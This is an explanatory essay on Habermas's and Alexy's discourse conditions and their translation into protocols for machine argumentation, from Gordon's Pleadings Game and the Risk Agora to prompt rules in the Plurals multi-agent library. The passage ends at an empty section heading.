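# Ideal speech conditions as rules for machine-simulated discourse

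## What are the ideal speech conditions, and what were they meant to do?

The ideal speech situation is a discussion in which everyone may speak freely and on equal terms, and only argument settles the outcome. The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas introduced the idea in the early 1970s. It became the core of discourse ethics, his theory that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in such a discussion. Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher at the University of Kiel, set out the conditions as a list of rules in 1978, and Habermas borrowed part of the list. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to turn these conditions into rules for computer programs that argue with one another.

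Habermas wanted to explain how people who no longer share a religion or a way of life can still find out, by arguing, which norms deserve their recognition. He was not writing for machines. Moulson (2026) reported in *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* that he died on 14 March 2026 in Starnberg, near Munich.

### Speaking to agree and speaking to get one's way

Habermas's theory starts from ordinary talk. Its central distinction is between communicative and strategic action, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates with a snowy road in a rural town. In one version, the neighbours talk, discover that they all want the road clear, and agree to take turns clearing it. In another, a rich recluse who is indifferent to his neighbours calls the mayor and hints that he may withhold a campaign donation unless the snow is cleared. Both versions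 end with a clear road. The neighbours engage in communicative action because they speak to reach a shared understanding, and each is open to changing their aims if someone offers a better reason. The recluse engages in strategic action because he enters the conversation with a fixed objective and uses words to produce an effect on the hearer.

Habermas did not object to strategic action in general. Markets depend on it, and a modern society could not function if every transaction required a sincere consensus. Critics have objected that he tended to picture strategic actors as selfish and solitary, although people can also cooperate reliably for strategic reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* treats that picture as incidental to the distinction, which seems right. More importantly, a strategic speaker can use the same sentences as an honest one. If the recluse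 tells the mayor that he is worried about the school bus, the mayor cannot tell from his words alone whether he is acting strategically.

Suppose one neighbour tells another, "You have to clear your stretch of road before seven, because the school bus can't get through." On Habermas's account, she has made three validity claims at once, which she implicitly undertakes to back up if challenged. She claims that what she says about the bus is true (truth), that she is entitled to make the demand (rightness), and that she means what she says (sincerity). Her neighbour can reject any of the three. The bus may have snow chains and get through easily, clearing the road may be the town's job, or she may be using the bus as a pretext because she leaves for work at seven.

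She would have to answer each objection differently. Evidence about the bus supports the truth claim, and reasons about who owes what to whom support the claim to rightness. To answer the doubt about her sincerity, she has to show that she is trustworthy, and further argument does little to show this.

Philosophers have disputed whether there are exactly three kinds of validity claim. One critic pointed out that a hearer can also object to an utterance because it is too loud or badly phrased. Another, Joseph Heath, argued that only the claim to truth is part of what an utterance means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Habermas assumed the threefold scheme more than he proved it. This damages his theory of meaning, but it does less harm to the scheme as a checklist of what can go wrong in an argument, which is the use that matters for designing one.

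In most conversations nobody challenges a claim, because speakers rely on the many things they already agree about. When a claim stays in dispute, they can switch to what Habermas called discourse. He used the word more narrowly than people do in everyday English, to mean exchanging reasons with the aim of convincing everyone involved to accept the claim.

### The discourse rules

Alexy's case for giving such an exchange rules begins with a regress, which Costa (2010) reconstructs in *As regras do discurso racional prático conforme Alexy*. The neighbour who supports "you ought to clear your stretch" with a fact about the bus is relying on a further rule, say that residents must keep a school route open. A sceptic can ask her to justify that rule, and then to justify the rule she offers in its support. Either this goes on forever or she stops at some point without giving a reason, and the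 whole justification then rests on an arbitrary decision. Alexy proposed to stop searching for a final premise and instead set conditions for how the argument is conducted. A result reached under those conditions counts as rational, though not as certain.

Habermas sorted the conditions into three levels. On the lowest are rules of logic and meaning: speakers may not contradict themselves, and they must use their terms consistently from one case to the next. The middle level holds sincerity and accountability. Participants may assert only what they genuinely believe, and when asked they must either justify an assertion or give reasons for declining to. The top level protects the discussion against coercion, repression and inequality, and it contains the rules that later authors quote most often:

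1. Everyone competent to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may (a) question any assertion, (b) introduce any assertion, and (c) express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from exercising the rights in rules 1 and 2.

The recluse's hint about his donation would be external coercion. Internal coercion is harder to define. A plausible case is a tenant who faces no threat but has deferred to the recluse for so long that contradicting him no longer occurs to her.

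These rules are a sample, and Habermas never gave a complete list. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) named the four conditions he considered most important: nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded; all participants have an equal chance to contribute; participants must mean what they say; and communication must be free of external and internal coercion, so that people say yes or no only because of the better reasons.

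The two lists overlap but differ in practical ways. Rule 2 gives everybody permission, whereas the 1998 wording requires equal opportunity. If the chair gives a neighbour only the last two minutes of a long meeting, the neighbour has permission but not equal opportunity. The 1998 wording also protects only people with something relevant to contribute, so somebody has to judge relevance before the discussion has properly started.

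Alexy's own system is considerably larger. As Alexy (1988) summarises it in *Problems of Discourse Theory*, it includes demands for non-contradiction, clear language, empirical truth and sincerity, together with rules that give everyone the right to participate and to equal consideration. His 1978 book also covers the burden of argument, that is, who owes a reason to whom. For moral argument three further demands matter most, and the snowy road shows what each would involve:

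- **Generalizability.** A resident who wants an exemption because of a bad back must grant the same exemption to anyone else with a bad back.
- **Consequences.** Whoever proposes a rota has to consider what it would do to the interests of each household.
- **The origin of convictions.** If a resident holds that shovelling is men's work, the others may ask how he came to think so, and whether the belief survives once he sees where he got it.

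One critic complained that such a list mixes several concepts of rationality. Alexy replied that practical rationality is complex, so analyzing it can only yield a complex model. The reply is fair, but it makes the rules harder to implement. Moral argument needs conditions that a short list leaves out, and some of these, such as scrutinizing where convictions come from, are much harder to check than a speaking order.

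### From rules of argument to valid norms

Nothing so far determines whether the neighbours' rota is fair. Habermas linked the rules to the validity of norms through two principles. Under the discourse principle, (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discourse about what people ought to do. He first applied (D) to morality and later widened it to all norms of action, including legal and political ones.

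(D) is the weaker of the two. By itself it gives participants no method for testing a norm. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, it mainly serves to expose invalid norms, and consensus reached in the right way is good evidence of validity but does not constitute it. Habermas went a little further, writing that while rational agreement on statements of fact merely points to the truth, agreement on moral norms helps to bring about the validity it indicates.

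The universalization principle, (U), provides the missing test for moral norms. A norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly and without coercion accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that general observance of it will have for each person's interests and values. An earlier version, from 1983, also required that those affected prefer these consequences to those of the known alternatives.

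One proposal might be that households take turns clearing the whole road, each for one week. A widow of eighty cannot lift a loaded shovel. A nurse on night shifts gets home just when the work has to start. A family with two cars and a long commute gains more from the clear road than anybody else. The proposal fails under (U) because the widow could not accept what general observance would mean for her, even though most households like the plan and it treats them all identically. If somebody then suggested that each household contribute what it can in labour, grit or money, the residents would have to test that norm from every position again, including that of whoever ends up doing most of the shovelling.

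Only the moral part of the quarrel falls under (U). Habermas distinguished moral questions, about what is equally good for all, from ethical questions, about who we are and how we want to live, and pragmatic questions, about the best means to a given end. "Would a hired plough be cheaper?" is pragmatic. "Are we the sort of street where people look after each other?" is ethical, and another street may answer it differently without being wrong. The same norm can raise all three kinds of question, so participants have to notice which kind they are answering.

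Habermas also had in mind an acceptance that rests on reasons, which he contrasted with a contract that each party signs for private advantage. If the widow agrees to the rota because the recluse has offered to pay her heating bill, the residents have a deal, quite possibly a good one, but they have not shown that the norm is valid.

The word "foreseeably" makes (U) possible for people to satisfy, because participants need to consider only the typical situations to which a norm will apply. They cannot anticipate cases like the winter in which the nurse breaks her leg. Habermas assigned such cases to a separate discourse about how to apply norms already justified. What people learn in that discourse can lead them to revise the norm.

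The link between (U) and the discourse rules is the weakest part of the argument. Habermas originally planned to derive (U) logically from two premises, the rules of discourse and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his critics believes that this derivation works, and among his followers William Rehg is a possible exception. By 1998 Habermas had retreated to presenting (U) as a proposal arrived at abductively, as the hypothesis that best explains what people are doing when they justify moral norms. Participants in a discussion could therefore follow every rule about speaking, questioning and sincerity without ever asking whether each affected person could live with the result, so anyone designing a discussion who wants them to ask that has to require it separately.

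### Why anyone who argues already presupposes the conditions

Habermas held that anyone who argues seriously has already assumed these conditions; he did not mean them as etiquette for meetings. People argue to convince each other, and a result is convincing only if reasons produced it. So anyone who treats the result of an argument as convincing must assume that nobody with a relevant objection was shut out, that everyone had a fair chance to speak, and that neither lies nor threats decided the outcome. If a resident said, "We convinced the whole road, once we had made sure the widow didn't hear about the meeting," she would undermine her claim to have convinced the road by admitting that they had kept someone out of the discussion.

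Philosophers call this kind of clash a performative contradiction, in which the act of saying something conflicts with what is said. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true at once, but a person who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and then the second half denies that she does. Habermas looked for this contradiction to identify the discourse rules. A rule belongs on the list if a speaker cannot argue against it without relying on it.

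Habermas held that the test identifies the rules without justifying them, whereas his colleague Karl-Otto Apel thought that an argument of this type could give the norms of a minimal ethics an ultimate justification. The necessity Habermas claimed for the rules is also conditional, because it depends on facts about human beings that could in principle have been otherwise. They coordinate their lives through language and have no working substitute for argument when their agreements break down, so they cannot opt out of its presuppositions.

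Alexy was even more cautious. According to Costa, he considered four ways of justifying discourse rules and found a defect in each. One can defend the rules as means to an end, such as settling conflicts without force, but then the end needs a justification. One can point out that people do in fact follow them, but that does not show that they should. One can define a practice by its rules and recommend it, but that is arbitrary. The fourth way is the argument from presupposition, which Alexy thought supports only a few fundamental rules. Those few are therefore better justified than the many other rules on the list, which include most of the demands specific to moral argument.

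Critics charged that the rules already carry moral content, which would make Habermas's derivation of morality from them circular. He replied that the rules impose only duties of argument. Open access to a discussion does not entail a universal norm of conduct, and freedom from coercion within it does not regulate how participants treat one another afterwards.

The presupposition argument applies only to speakers who are trying to convince someone, and the recluse on the telephone is not. Habermas also argued that strategic speech is parasitic on honest speech, but his version of that thesis has persuaded few commentators. If a designer cannot assume that the participants want to convince and be convinced, somebody has to impose the conditions as rules.

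### An idealization, and why nobody can build it

No actual discussion has ever met all the conditions, and Habermas did not expect one to. His later term, "pragmatic presuppositions", fits his view better than the early "ideal speech situation", which suggests a place that one might construct with enough care. Participants assume that the conditions hold well enough and treat the outcome as valid on that assumption, so discovering a violation casts doubt on the outcome. The conditions serve as a standard for criticising real discussions, which meet it to varying degrees.

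One reason to read the conditions this way is what a claim to truth involves. Habermas distinguished between "justified in our context" and "justified in every context". Anyone who claims that something is true takes on the obligation to defend it against all future objections, and only an argument that could continue indefinitely would meet that obligation. The residents' discussion can't do this, because their meeting ends at ten. Another reason is political. Habermas objected to philosophers designing the norms of a good society themselves, because he thought that task belonged to the citizens. He also wanted actual people to hold the discussion.

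Alexy worked out what a fully ideal discourse would require: unlimited time and participation, complete freedom from constraint and prejudice, complete clarity of language, complete empirical information, and complete readiness to change roles. People who met these conditions would have to be immortal, among other things, and would no longer be the people who began the discussion. Nobody can predict how real people would judge under such unreal conditions, so Alexy thought it possible that two incompatible norms would both survive even an endless discussion, and that a later argument could overturn any consensus. He still considered the ideal useful because real discussions can approximate it and an uncertain criterion is better than none.

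Alexy's discourse rules also do not give real discussions an algorithm, because they do not lead to exactly one result in a finite number of steps. He gave three reasons for this. The rules do not fix the starting points, since participants bring their own convictions and interests. They do not prescribe every step of the argument, and speakers can satisfy some of them only approximately. To get a program that stops with an answer, a programmer has to add opening positions, a stopping point, and a way to settle remaining disputes.

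### Three places to write a condition

Recent attempts to supply these additions mostly use language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to the text they receive. The text that a user or another program gives the model, called a prompt, can include a persona, a description of the person whose viewpoint the model should express. Separate models could play the widow, the nurse and the recluse, or a single model could play them all in turn. A discourse in which programs produce all the contributions is called a simulated discourse.

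A designer can write a discourse condition into such a system as three kinds of rule. A prompt rule states the condition in words to the model, which may not follow it. A protocol rule is one the surrounding program enforces, for instance by controlling the speaking order or rejecting moves that aren't allowed at that point. A decision rule determines which argument or proposal has prevailed, by a formal test, a vote, or the verdict of a judge model, which is a language model that scores arguments or chooses between them.

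A condition's effect depends on whether it is implemented as a prompt rule, a protocol rule or a decision rule. For example, the right to question any assertion might become a prompt rule such as "challenge any claim you doubt", which a model inclined to agree could ignore for the entire discussion. As a protocol rule, it could mean that the program offers every persona a chance to object after each assertion, which guarantees the opportunity even if nobody uses it. As a decision rule, it could mean that an assertion with an unanswered objection counts as defeated. This would give the objector far more power than Habermas's wording does, because a frivolous objection would defeat a sound claim whenever the discussion ended before anyone replied.

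## How were the discourse rules first turned into a machine protocol?

The earliest systems predate language models and worked on logical formulas instead of ordinary sentences. Because these programs could not follow an instruction to argue fairly, designers had to write any discourse condition they wanted as a protocol rule or a decision rule, and define every move a participant could make.

### A referee for two litigants

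Thomas Gordon, a researcher at Germany's national research centre for computer science, modelled pleading in *The Pleadings Game* (1993). Pleading is the stage of a civil case in which the two parties find out what they disagree about before the court decides anything. Gordon took his norms from Alexy's theory of legal argumentation and wrote a working program that makes two players follow them. According to *Gordon's Pleadings Game*, this game effectively brought Alexy's views into research on artificial intelligence and law.

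Gordon formalized six norms. A party may not contradict himself. If he concedes that a legal rule is valid, he must accept it in every case that meets its conditions; this requirement is a legal counterpart of generalizability. He may not deny what necessarily follows from his own claims. The other three norms keep the dispute focused. A party may argue for a claim only after the opponent has denied it and while it is still at issue. He may rebut an argument only with one at least as strong, and may defeat a rebuttal only with a stronger one.

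In Gordon's example, Smith and Jones have each lent Miller money to buy an oil tanker, with the ship as security, and Miller defaults on both loans. Who gets paid first depends partly on whether Smith took the steps that make his claim on the ship legally effective. Smith argues that taking possession of the ship was enough under the commercial code, which covers goods. Jones makes him argue that a ship counts as goods, demands proof of possession, and objects that the Ship Mortgage Act requires a filed statement. Smith replies that the code is newer than the Act, and Jones answers that the Act outranks the code because it is federal law. The game ends in a draw with six claims still open, including whether Smith has possession and whether he filed, and the case goes to trial.

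Gordon had to weaken the ban on self-contradiction so that a program could enforce it. A party's claims have infinitely many logical consequences, and no procedure can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from others. The program therefore checks only a limited, computable set of consequences and can miss contradictions that take a longer chain of inference to derive. To make sure the game ends, the program also forbids retraction, allows at most one answer to each statement, and stops the game when no relevant statement is left to answer.

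Gordon concluded that a machine can monitor a discussion for breaches of discourse norms, but he left the decision to a human judge. He expected fair norms of this kind to achieve only imperfect procedural justice, the philosopher John Rawls's term for a procedure that aims at the right outcome without guaranteeing it.

### Debating whether a chemical causes cancer

Seven years later Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, adopted more of the rules on Alexy's list and allowed any finite number of participants. Their system, the Risk Agora, is a formal design for representing debates on whether a given chemical causes cancer. They presented it at a conference in 2000, and the paper is online as McBurney and Parsons (2013), *Risk Agoras*.

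The evidence on such questions often conflicts. McBurney and Parsons, in *Intelligent Systems to Support Deliberative Democracy in Environmental Regulation*, give the example of formaldehyde. It caused significantly more nasal cancers in rats but not in mice, and studies of people exposed to high levels at work found no significant increase. Toxicologists have to argue about which findings apply to humans, and a system that stores only their conclusions would lose the reasons for them.

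McBurney and Parsons saw scientific debate as a discussion among reasonable, willing participants who yield only to the force of arguments. Habermas and Alexy had already written rules for such discussions in their work on moral argument. McBurney and Parsons did not believe that science has universal standards for judging theories. They thought it succeeds partly because anyone may contest a proposed explanation, and because scientists hold even an accepted explanation only until a better one turns up.

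McBurney and Parsons (2000) added a political reason in *Risk Agoras*, a companion article with the same main title. Statistical tests require judgement, even though they look like mechanical rules, and standard practice ignores the consequences of a wrong answer, which can affect some people more than others. They argued that a debate framework such as Habermas's would let more people take part and help non-experts see where scientists had used their judgement.

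### From Alexy's rules to legal moves

McBurney and Parsons restated Alexy's rules as ten properties, P1 to P10, that the Agora should have. They changed some of the wording and order and added P8. They dropped the rules about relevance because each debate would concern a single chemical. They also dropped Alexy's rules for ethical matters, so the Agora has no counterpart to his demands on moral argument, such as generalizability or scrutiny of a conviction's origins.

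| Property | What it requires | How the Agora provides it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Anyone may take part and may move at any time, subject to the conditions on each move | No rule excludes anyone |
| P2 | Participants accept the shared formal language and the scales of confidence | Overall design |
| P3 | A speaker needs an argument before asserting a claim or a consequence of it | Conditions on the *propose* and *assert* moves |
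| P4 | Anyone may question or challenge any claim or consequence | *Query* and *contest* moves |
| P5 | Whoever asserts something must show the argument on request | Duty to answer a query |
| P6 | Anyone may challenge premises, rules of inference and stated confidence | A separate *contest* move for each |
| P7 | Others may argue for the same claim with different degrees of confidence | Moves for accepting claims and changing labels |
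| P8 | A speaker under challenge may qualify the claim or argument | A move for adding a premise |
| P9 | A speaker owes no further defence if nobody offers a counterargument | No move demands one |
| P10 | Nobody may contradict themselves | Block on asserting the opposite before retracting |

An argument in this system starts from premises and applies rules of inference step by step, passing through intermediate statements until it reaches the claim. McBurney and Parsons write it as a triple (*G*, *R*, *θ*), where *G* holds the premises and intermediate statements, *R* the rules of inference and *θ* the claim. The speaker labels each part with her confidence in it, for instance on a scale of Certain, Confirmed, Probable, Plausible, Supported and Open, from highest to lowest. No rule ties the labels to one another, so she may call her premises Plausible and her claim Confirmed, and it is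 up to the others to object.

A participant who proposes a claim announces that she has an argument for it. If she asserts the claim, she adds that she finds the argument compelling. Anyone else may then query the claim, and she must immediately show her argument. Others may also contest the claim. If someone queries a contester, the contester must either give the claim a different label or put forward its negation. When attacked, the original speaker can narrow her case by adding a premise (perhaps that the dose is high), revise her labels, or retract the claim. The system keeps a commitment store for each participant, which lists the claims she has proposed, asserted or accepted, with her label for each. Retracting a claim removes it from the list.

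The translation changed some of the conditions. Habermas let everyone introduce any assertion, whereas P3 admits only assertions that come with an argument. He also let speakers answer a challenge by giving reasons for declining to justify themselves, which the Agora does not. P1 to P10 neither require speakers to mean what they say nor forbid coercion, and the 2000 version has no move for expressing a desire or a need.

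Theorem 1 states that the Agora has all ten properties. In a short proof, McBurney and Parsons name the rules that provide each property, and for P1 and P2 they point to the design as a whole. The proof establishes that participants have certain moves available and owe one another certain replies, but not that anyone will use the moves or that a debate using them will arrive at the truth.

The match for P10 is also less close than it appears. The rule behind it stops a participant from asserting the exact negation of a claim she has asserted and not retracted. It does not cover claims she has only proposed, and it would not catch three assertions that are inconsistent only when taken together, although Gordon's program could have caught some inconsistencies of that kind.

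### How the sample debate goes

McBurney and Parsons also needed a way to record where a debate stands at any moment. They gave Nature a commitment store of its own, which the system updates after every move on behalf of the whole community. This is the Agora's decision rule, and it assigns labels as follows:

- Open, if nobody has given an argument for the claim.
- Supported, if somebody has.
- Plausible, if somebody has given an argument whose parts are consistent with one another.
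- Probable, if in addition nobody has rebutted it, that is, argued for the opposite claim.
- Confirmed, if nobody has undercut it either, that is, argued against one of its premises or intermediate steps.
- Certain, if the claim is a logical truth.

Their example concerns an imaginary chemical, X, and the claim that X causes cancer in humans. At the start, both this claim and its negation are Open.

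The first participant asserts the claim. The second asks for her argument, and the first cites experiments in which X caused significant cancers in rats, and the rule that what is carcinogenic in an animal species is carcinogenic in humans. Nobody has argued against her yet, so the claim jumps from Open to Confirmed.

The second participant then contests it. When a third asks him to explain, he proposes that X does *not* cause cancer in humans and labels this Plausible. When the first participant asks for his argument, the second answers that the human body produces X naturally, and that chemicals that occur naturally in the body are not carcinogenic. The original claim falls to Plausible, and its negation rises from Open to Plausible.

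A fourth participant now argues that the general premise in that answer is false, because rats also produce X naturally and X gave them cancer, but this attack changes neither label.

The fourth participant has found a counterexample to the generalization on which the case for safety rests, which by ordinary standards refutes that case. The claim that X causes cancer nevertheless stays at Plausible, because the decision rule checks only whether someone has posted a rebuttal. The negation also stays at Plausible, since that label requires only a consistent argument. Formal argument semantics, a family of methods for computing which arguments survive all attacks, would reinstate the original claim here.

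The strength of a counterargument makes no difference either. The second participant rated his own conclusion only Plausible, yet it defeated a claim that the first participant had rated Confirmed. He could even have used an internally inconsistent argument, because a rebuttal is not defined as having to be consistent. Under the written rule for contesting a claim, the negation must have a higher label than the claim, so a strict referee would not have accepted his reply to the third participant, though he could have made the same proposal unprompted. The opposite error occurs earlier in the debate, when one set of rat experiments counts as confirmation only because nobody has replied.

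McBurney and Parsons also considered giving Nature the lowest or highest label that any supporter of the claim had chosen, or deciding by majority opinion or a weighted vote. Each of these would let people's confidence decide the label. The rule instead looks at the arguments themselves, which is closer to Habermas's intention and alerts a regulator that an objection is on record. Its weakness is that it records objections without weighing them.

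In a second theorem, McBurney and Parsons proved that a claim has the label Confirmed, and so counts as currently accepted, exactly when it has a provisional proof. A provisional proof is a consistent argument that nobody has rebutted or undercut. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it assumes that participants eventually assert every argument there is. This reintroduces an ideal condition that cannot be guaranteed in a debate with a deadline.

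### Zeno's standards of proof

Zeno, a city planning system that Gordon and Nikos Karacapilidis published in 1997, offered a different way of working out where a debate stands. Rehg, McBurney and Parsons compared it with the Agora in *Computer Decision-Support Systems for Public Argumentation* (2001). Participants in Zeno raise issues, take positions on them, and attach arguments for and against. If the issue is where to build an airport, an argument for one site might be that it has easy access, and an argument against it that the land is private. Participants can also state preferences, for instance that easy access matters more than public ownership. Gordon explained in *The Zeno Argumentation Framework* that they can argue about preferences as they would about any other position, and that new arguments can make an acceptable position unacceptable or the reverse.

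Whether a position counts as acceptable depends on a standard of proof, and Zeno has five, with names that mostly come from the law. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Argumentation and Standards of Proof*, define them in plain terms:

- Scintilla of evidence: the option has some argument in its favour.
- Preponderance of evidence: the arguments for it outweigh those against, given the stated preferences.
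- No better alternative: the preferences favour no other option over it.
- Best choice: the preferences favour it over every other option.
- Beyond a reasonable doubt: there is no argument against it and none for an alternative.

In Zeno, different issues in the same debate can have different standards of proof, which would have changed the outcome for chemical X. The premise about naturally occurring chemicals could become a separate issue. If it failed its standard once the rat evidence came in, the argument resting on it would no longer count, and the original claim could recover and even meet the standard of beyond a reasonable doubt. Somebody still has to choose the standards, and the choice matters because a claim with one weak argument for it and three good ones against it passes the first standard but fails the second.

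Atkinson and Bench-Capon objected that the list mixes two kinds of question. Three of the standards suit statements of fact, while "no better alternative" and "best choice" concern purposes and preferences, and so do not seem to belong on the same scale. The objection is a good one, because which airport site is best depends partly on what people want, whereas whether X causes cancer does not.

Zeno was a looser protocol than the Agora. Its designers had not published a definitive list of moves, and the system tracked breaches of its rules without preventing them, which gave participants more flexibility. It was unclear whether Zeno required participants to justify their claims on request, as the Agora does.

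Gordon's team later piloted versions of Zeno in German cities, including Hamburg and Berlin. They found that citizens without training, who made up most of its intended users, could not manage the preferences between arguments, which were Zeno's remedy for the Agora's crude labels. The later versions kept the issues, positions and arguments but dropped the evaluation.

### Adding values and a regulator

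Deciding what to do about a chemical takes more than facts about it. In their paper on environmental regulation, McBurney and Parsons extended the Agora to cover six kinds of statement, adapted from Habermas's classification of speech acts.

Factual statements describe the world, and inferential statements draw conclusions from what others have said. Connection statements assert relationships between the parties, including duties. Participants use value statements to report what they prefer or how much an outcome matters to them, which restores part of Habermas's right to express attitudes, desires and needs. Procedural statements concern the debate itself, such as who may take part or what is on the agenda. Obligation statements impose duties, such as limiting sales of a substance.

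The example is a debate about genetically modified food. One participant says such food may be unsafe, citing experiments in which rodents that ate modified potatoes developed more tumours. A second accepts this and places a large negative value on having modified organisms in the food chain. A third objects that the inference holds only if rodents and humans are sufficiently alike. A fourth does not mind modified organisms as long as labels disclose them, and a fifth adds that food companies have a duty to inform consumers. A sixth says modified crops could end hunger in poor countries, and the second replies that corporate concentration would make poverty there worse. The fifth then proposes, as a point of procedure, to consider only the consequences at home. The fourth answers that she would value a decision more if it considered the whole world.

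That exchange justifies adding procedural statements. If the fifth participant's proposal succeeded, the argument about hunger would be excluded without anyone answering it. Debates about who may speak and on what are often debates about the result, and the extended Agora at least lets participants hold them openly. McBurney and Parsons expected the formal moves to make people state their positions more clearly and so help with trade-offs, but they did not claim that participants would end up agreeing.

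The new statements let participants in the extended Agora disagree about moral questions, but the extension did not restore Alexy's rules for moral argument. A participant can contest a value statement only by doubting the speaker's sincerity. If she believes that he places no value on the lives of people abroad, she cannot challenge the valuation itself, and it stands alongside everyone else's. Alexy's rules would have let her ask how he came to hold it.

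Obligation statements depart further from the discourse rules. P4 let anyone challenge any claim, but only the authorized regulator may make obligation statements, and nobody may contest them within the Agora, although McBurney and Parsons note that people can still go to court. There are good practical reasons for these limits, since a debate about a new chemical could continue for decades while people are using it. However, the published rules do not require the regulator to follow the better-supported side.

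### What the designers concluded

The 2001 comparison of the Agora and Zeno also assessed what such systems could achieve. Its first author, William Rehg, was sympathetic to the theory behind the Agora and may have defended Habermas's derivation of (U). His co-authors were two of the Agora's designers.

Rehg and colleagues found that a designer can build in what they called formal inclusivity, an equal right for anyone to enter the process. Both systems have it, because neither openly limits who may participate. But the Agora's designers intended it to reconstruct debates, not to host them live, so a participant may stand for a position instead of being a real person taking part. Somebody then has to put each position into formal terms.

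Giving everyone the right to enter the discussion does not ensure that they take part. If the planners and the developers do most of their talking elsewhere, the system's record is inaccurate, and the status it reports for each claim is wrong. An authority could make everyone use the system, but some people would still know the rules and the software better than others, which tends to favour the educated.

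The formalism can also exclude people, because the debate leaves out any viewpoint that rests on an argument the system cannot represent. Appeals to authority or emotion are likely to be excluded, since their validity depends heavily on context. Rehg and colleagues cite research on illiterate Uzbek peasants who appeared to violate rules of deduction. On one interpretation, they reasoned well enough but weighed each premise by the experience of the person who offered it. A system that did not account for that experience could not represent their arguments.

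Both designs reduce this danger. Participants in the Agora can challenge rules of inference and propose new ones, while Zeno lets users choose among standards of proof and break its norms, with some loss of efficiency. Neither design eliminates the danger, because someone whose way of arguing does not fit the notation must learn the notation before objecting to it.

Rehg and colleagues were most sceptical that formal rules could ensure equality and prevent coercion. They expected some users to become "locally powerful" because they handled the system well or because it suited their style of reasoning. Even with good intentions, these users might dismiss other views too quickly, and the decision would then rest on less information and have less claim to acceptance. Rehg and colleagues cited the launch of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. On one account, inequalities and subtle coercion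 in NASA's discussions led managers to underestimate important data. They concluded that no set of formal rules can guarantee all participants an equal freedom to express and revise their views. A designer can supply the necessary moves, but finding out whether people are free to make them requires studying the system in use.

The Agora's labels make this limit more serious. The tenant who has deferred to the recluse for years would have every right to contest his claims there. But if he gave a consistent argument and neither she nor anyone else objected, the system would mark his claim Confirmed, just as it would if she had thought it over and agreed.

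## What happens when the conditions are written into prompts for language models?

In the Agora, a viewpoint counted only after someone had formalized it. Language models accept ordinary sentences, so a designer can copy a discourse condition into a prompt almost as Habermas worded it, without defining any legal moves. But Gordon's program could reject an illegal move, whereas a model may fail to follow a rule in its prompt. It may also produce text that only appears to comply, so researchers need a way to tell whether a rule changed more than the wording of the output.

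### Nine ideals, four instructions

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library for setting up groups of language models that work on a question together. The library draws on theories of deliberative democracy, including Habermas's, which tie the legitimacy of political decisions to public reasoning among citizens. Users choose a persona for each agent (a language model with its own instructions) and decide which agents see whose answers. They can also add prompt rules about how an agent should treat what the others have written.

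Ashkinaze and colleagues based these rules on nine ideals that political theorists had already compiled, most of them in two versions. The first generation of theorists, including Habermas, emphasized rational argument and consensus. The second generation also valued testimony and storytelling, and thought a discussion could succeed by clarifying a disagreement without ending it. Two members of the team decided which ideals made sense for AI agents and turned those into instructions.

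| Ideal | What became of it in Plurals |
|---|---|
| Respect | Kept: respect each other's viewpoints |
| Reasons | Kept. First generation: give rational arguments more weight than emotional ones. Second: show empathy and value narrative, rhetoric and testimony |
| Consensus | Kept. First generation: reach consensus through rational-critical debate. Second: understand where everyone is coming from and clarify the conflict |
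| Common good | Kept. First generation: aim for the common good. Second: the same, but self-interest is acceptable within the limits of fairness |
| Equality | Dropped, because the library lets users give some voices more weight on purpose |
| Absence of power | Dropped, because agents do not necessarily see who the others are |
| Sincerity | Dropped, because AI agents have no notion of sincerity |
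| Publicity | Dropped as not applicable to AI agents |
| Accountability | Dropped, because agents make no decisions and so cannot answer for them |

None of the four conditions that Habermas considered most important in 1998 became an instruction. Equality, sincerity and freedom from coercion correspond to three of the dropped ideals, and inclusion was also dropped because it is part of the second-generation version of equality. The remaining instructions mostly concern a speaker's tone and aims. The preference for rational over emotional arguments is not one of the discourse rules, and it fits poorly with everyone's right to express attitudes, desires and needs. Habermas contrasted good reasons with force and deception, and a speaker who is upset can still have a good reason.

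Accountability in the list of ideals means answering to constituents or fellow citizens, whereas in Habermas's discourse rules it means justifying an assertion when somebody asks. A language model can justify its assertions on request, and the Agora had a move for this, but no instruction in Plurals requires it.

Dropping equality is at least an explicit choice. In one of the library's sample programs, four personas review an email about a workplace incident. A woman's critique goes to a personnel manager, a public relations officer and a new employee, and she sees none of their replies. A company looking for problems in its email could reasonably want that arrangement. The case for dropping the condition that power be absent is weaker. Hiding the agents' identities removes one way that status can affect a discussion, but the user who decides whose text reaches whom still has power over the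 result. A persona's description can also make it deferential, as with the tenant who no longer thinks of contradicting the recluse.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had models debate 30 American ballot initiatives using two prompts that differed in a single line, an instruction either to favour rational arguments or to value emotional forms of communication. Twenty online workers each saw ten pairs of texts and picked the text in each pair that better fitted a given instruction. They were right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers looking for the rational text did better (93%) than those looking for the emotional one (83%).

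The models had followed the instruction clearly enough for the workers to notice, but this is evidence only about style. A debater can sound rational while ignoring every objection, and the workers saw only the final response from each debate. The test also did not cover the instructions on respect, consensus or the common good. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that some lines in their longer templates may not affect the models. While developing the library, they noticed that agents kept to their personas better when told to avoid being "overly polite", which suggests that an instruction to be respectful could discourage disagreement.

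They also ran three experiments on whether simulated groups write more appealing proposals than a single model. Conservatives preferred the group's proposal for a solar panel company in 88% of trials. Liberals preferred its proposals for charter schools in 69% and for homeless shelters in 66%. These experiments do not test the deliberative instructions, because none used the first- or second-generation templates. In the solar panel experiment, the ten simulated conservatives did not see each other's answers, which a moderator then combined. The proposals were also meant to appeal to an audience, and speaking with that aim is strategic action in Habermas's sense.

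### One model writes the whole discussion

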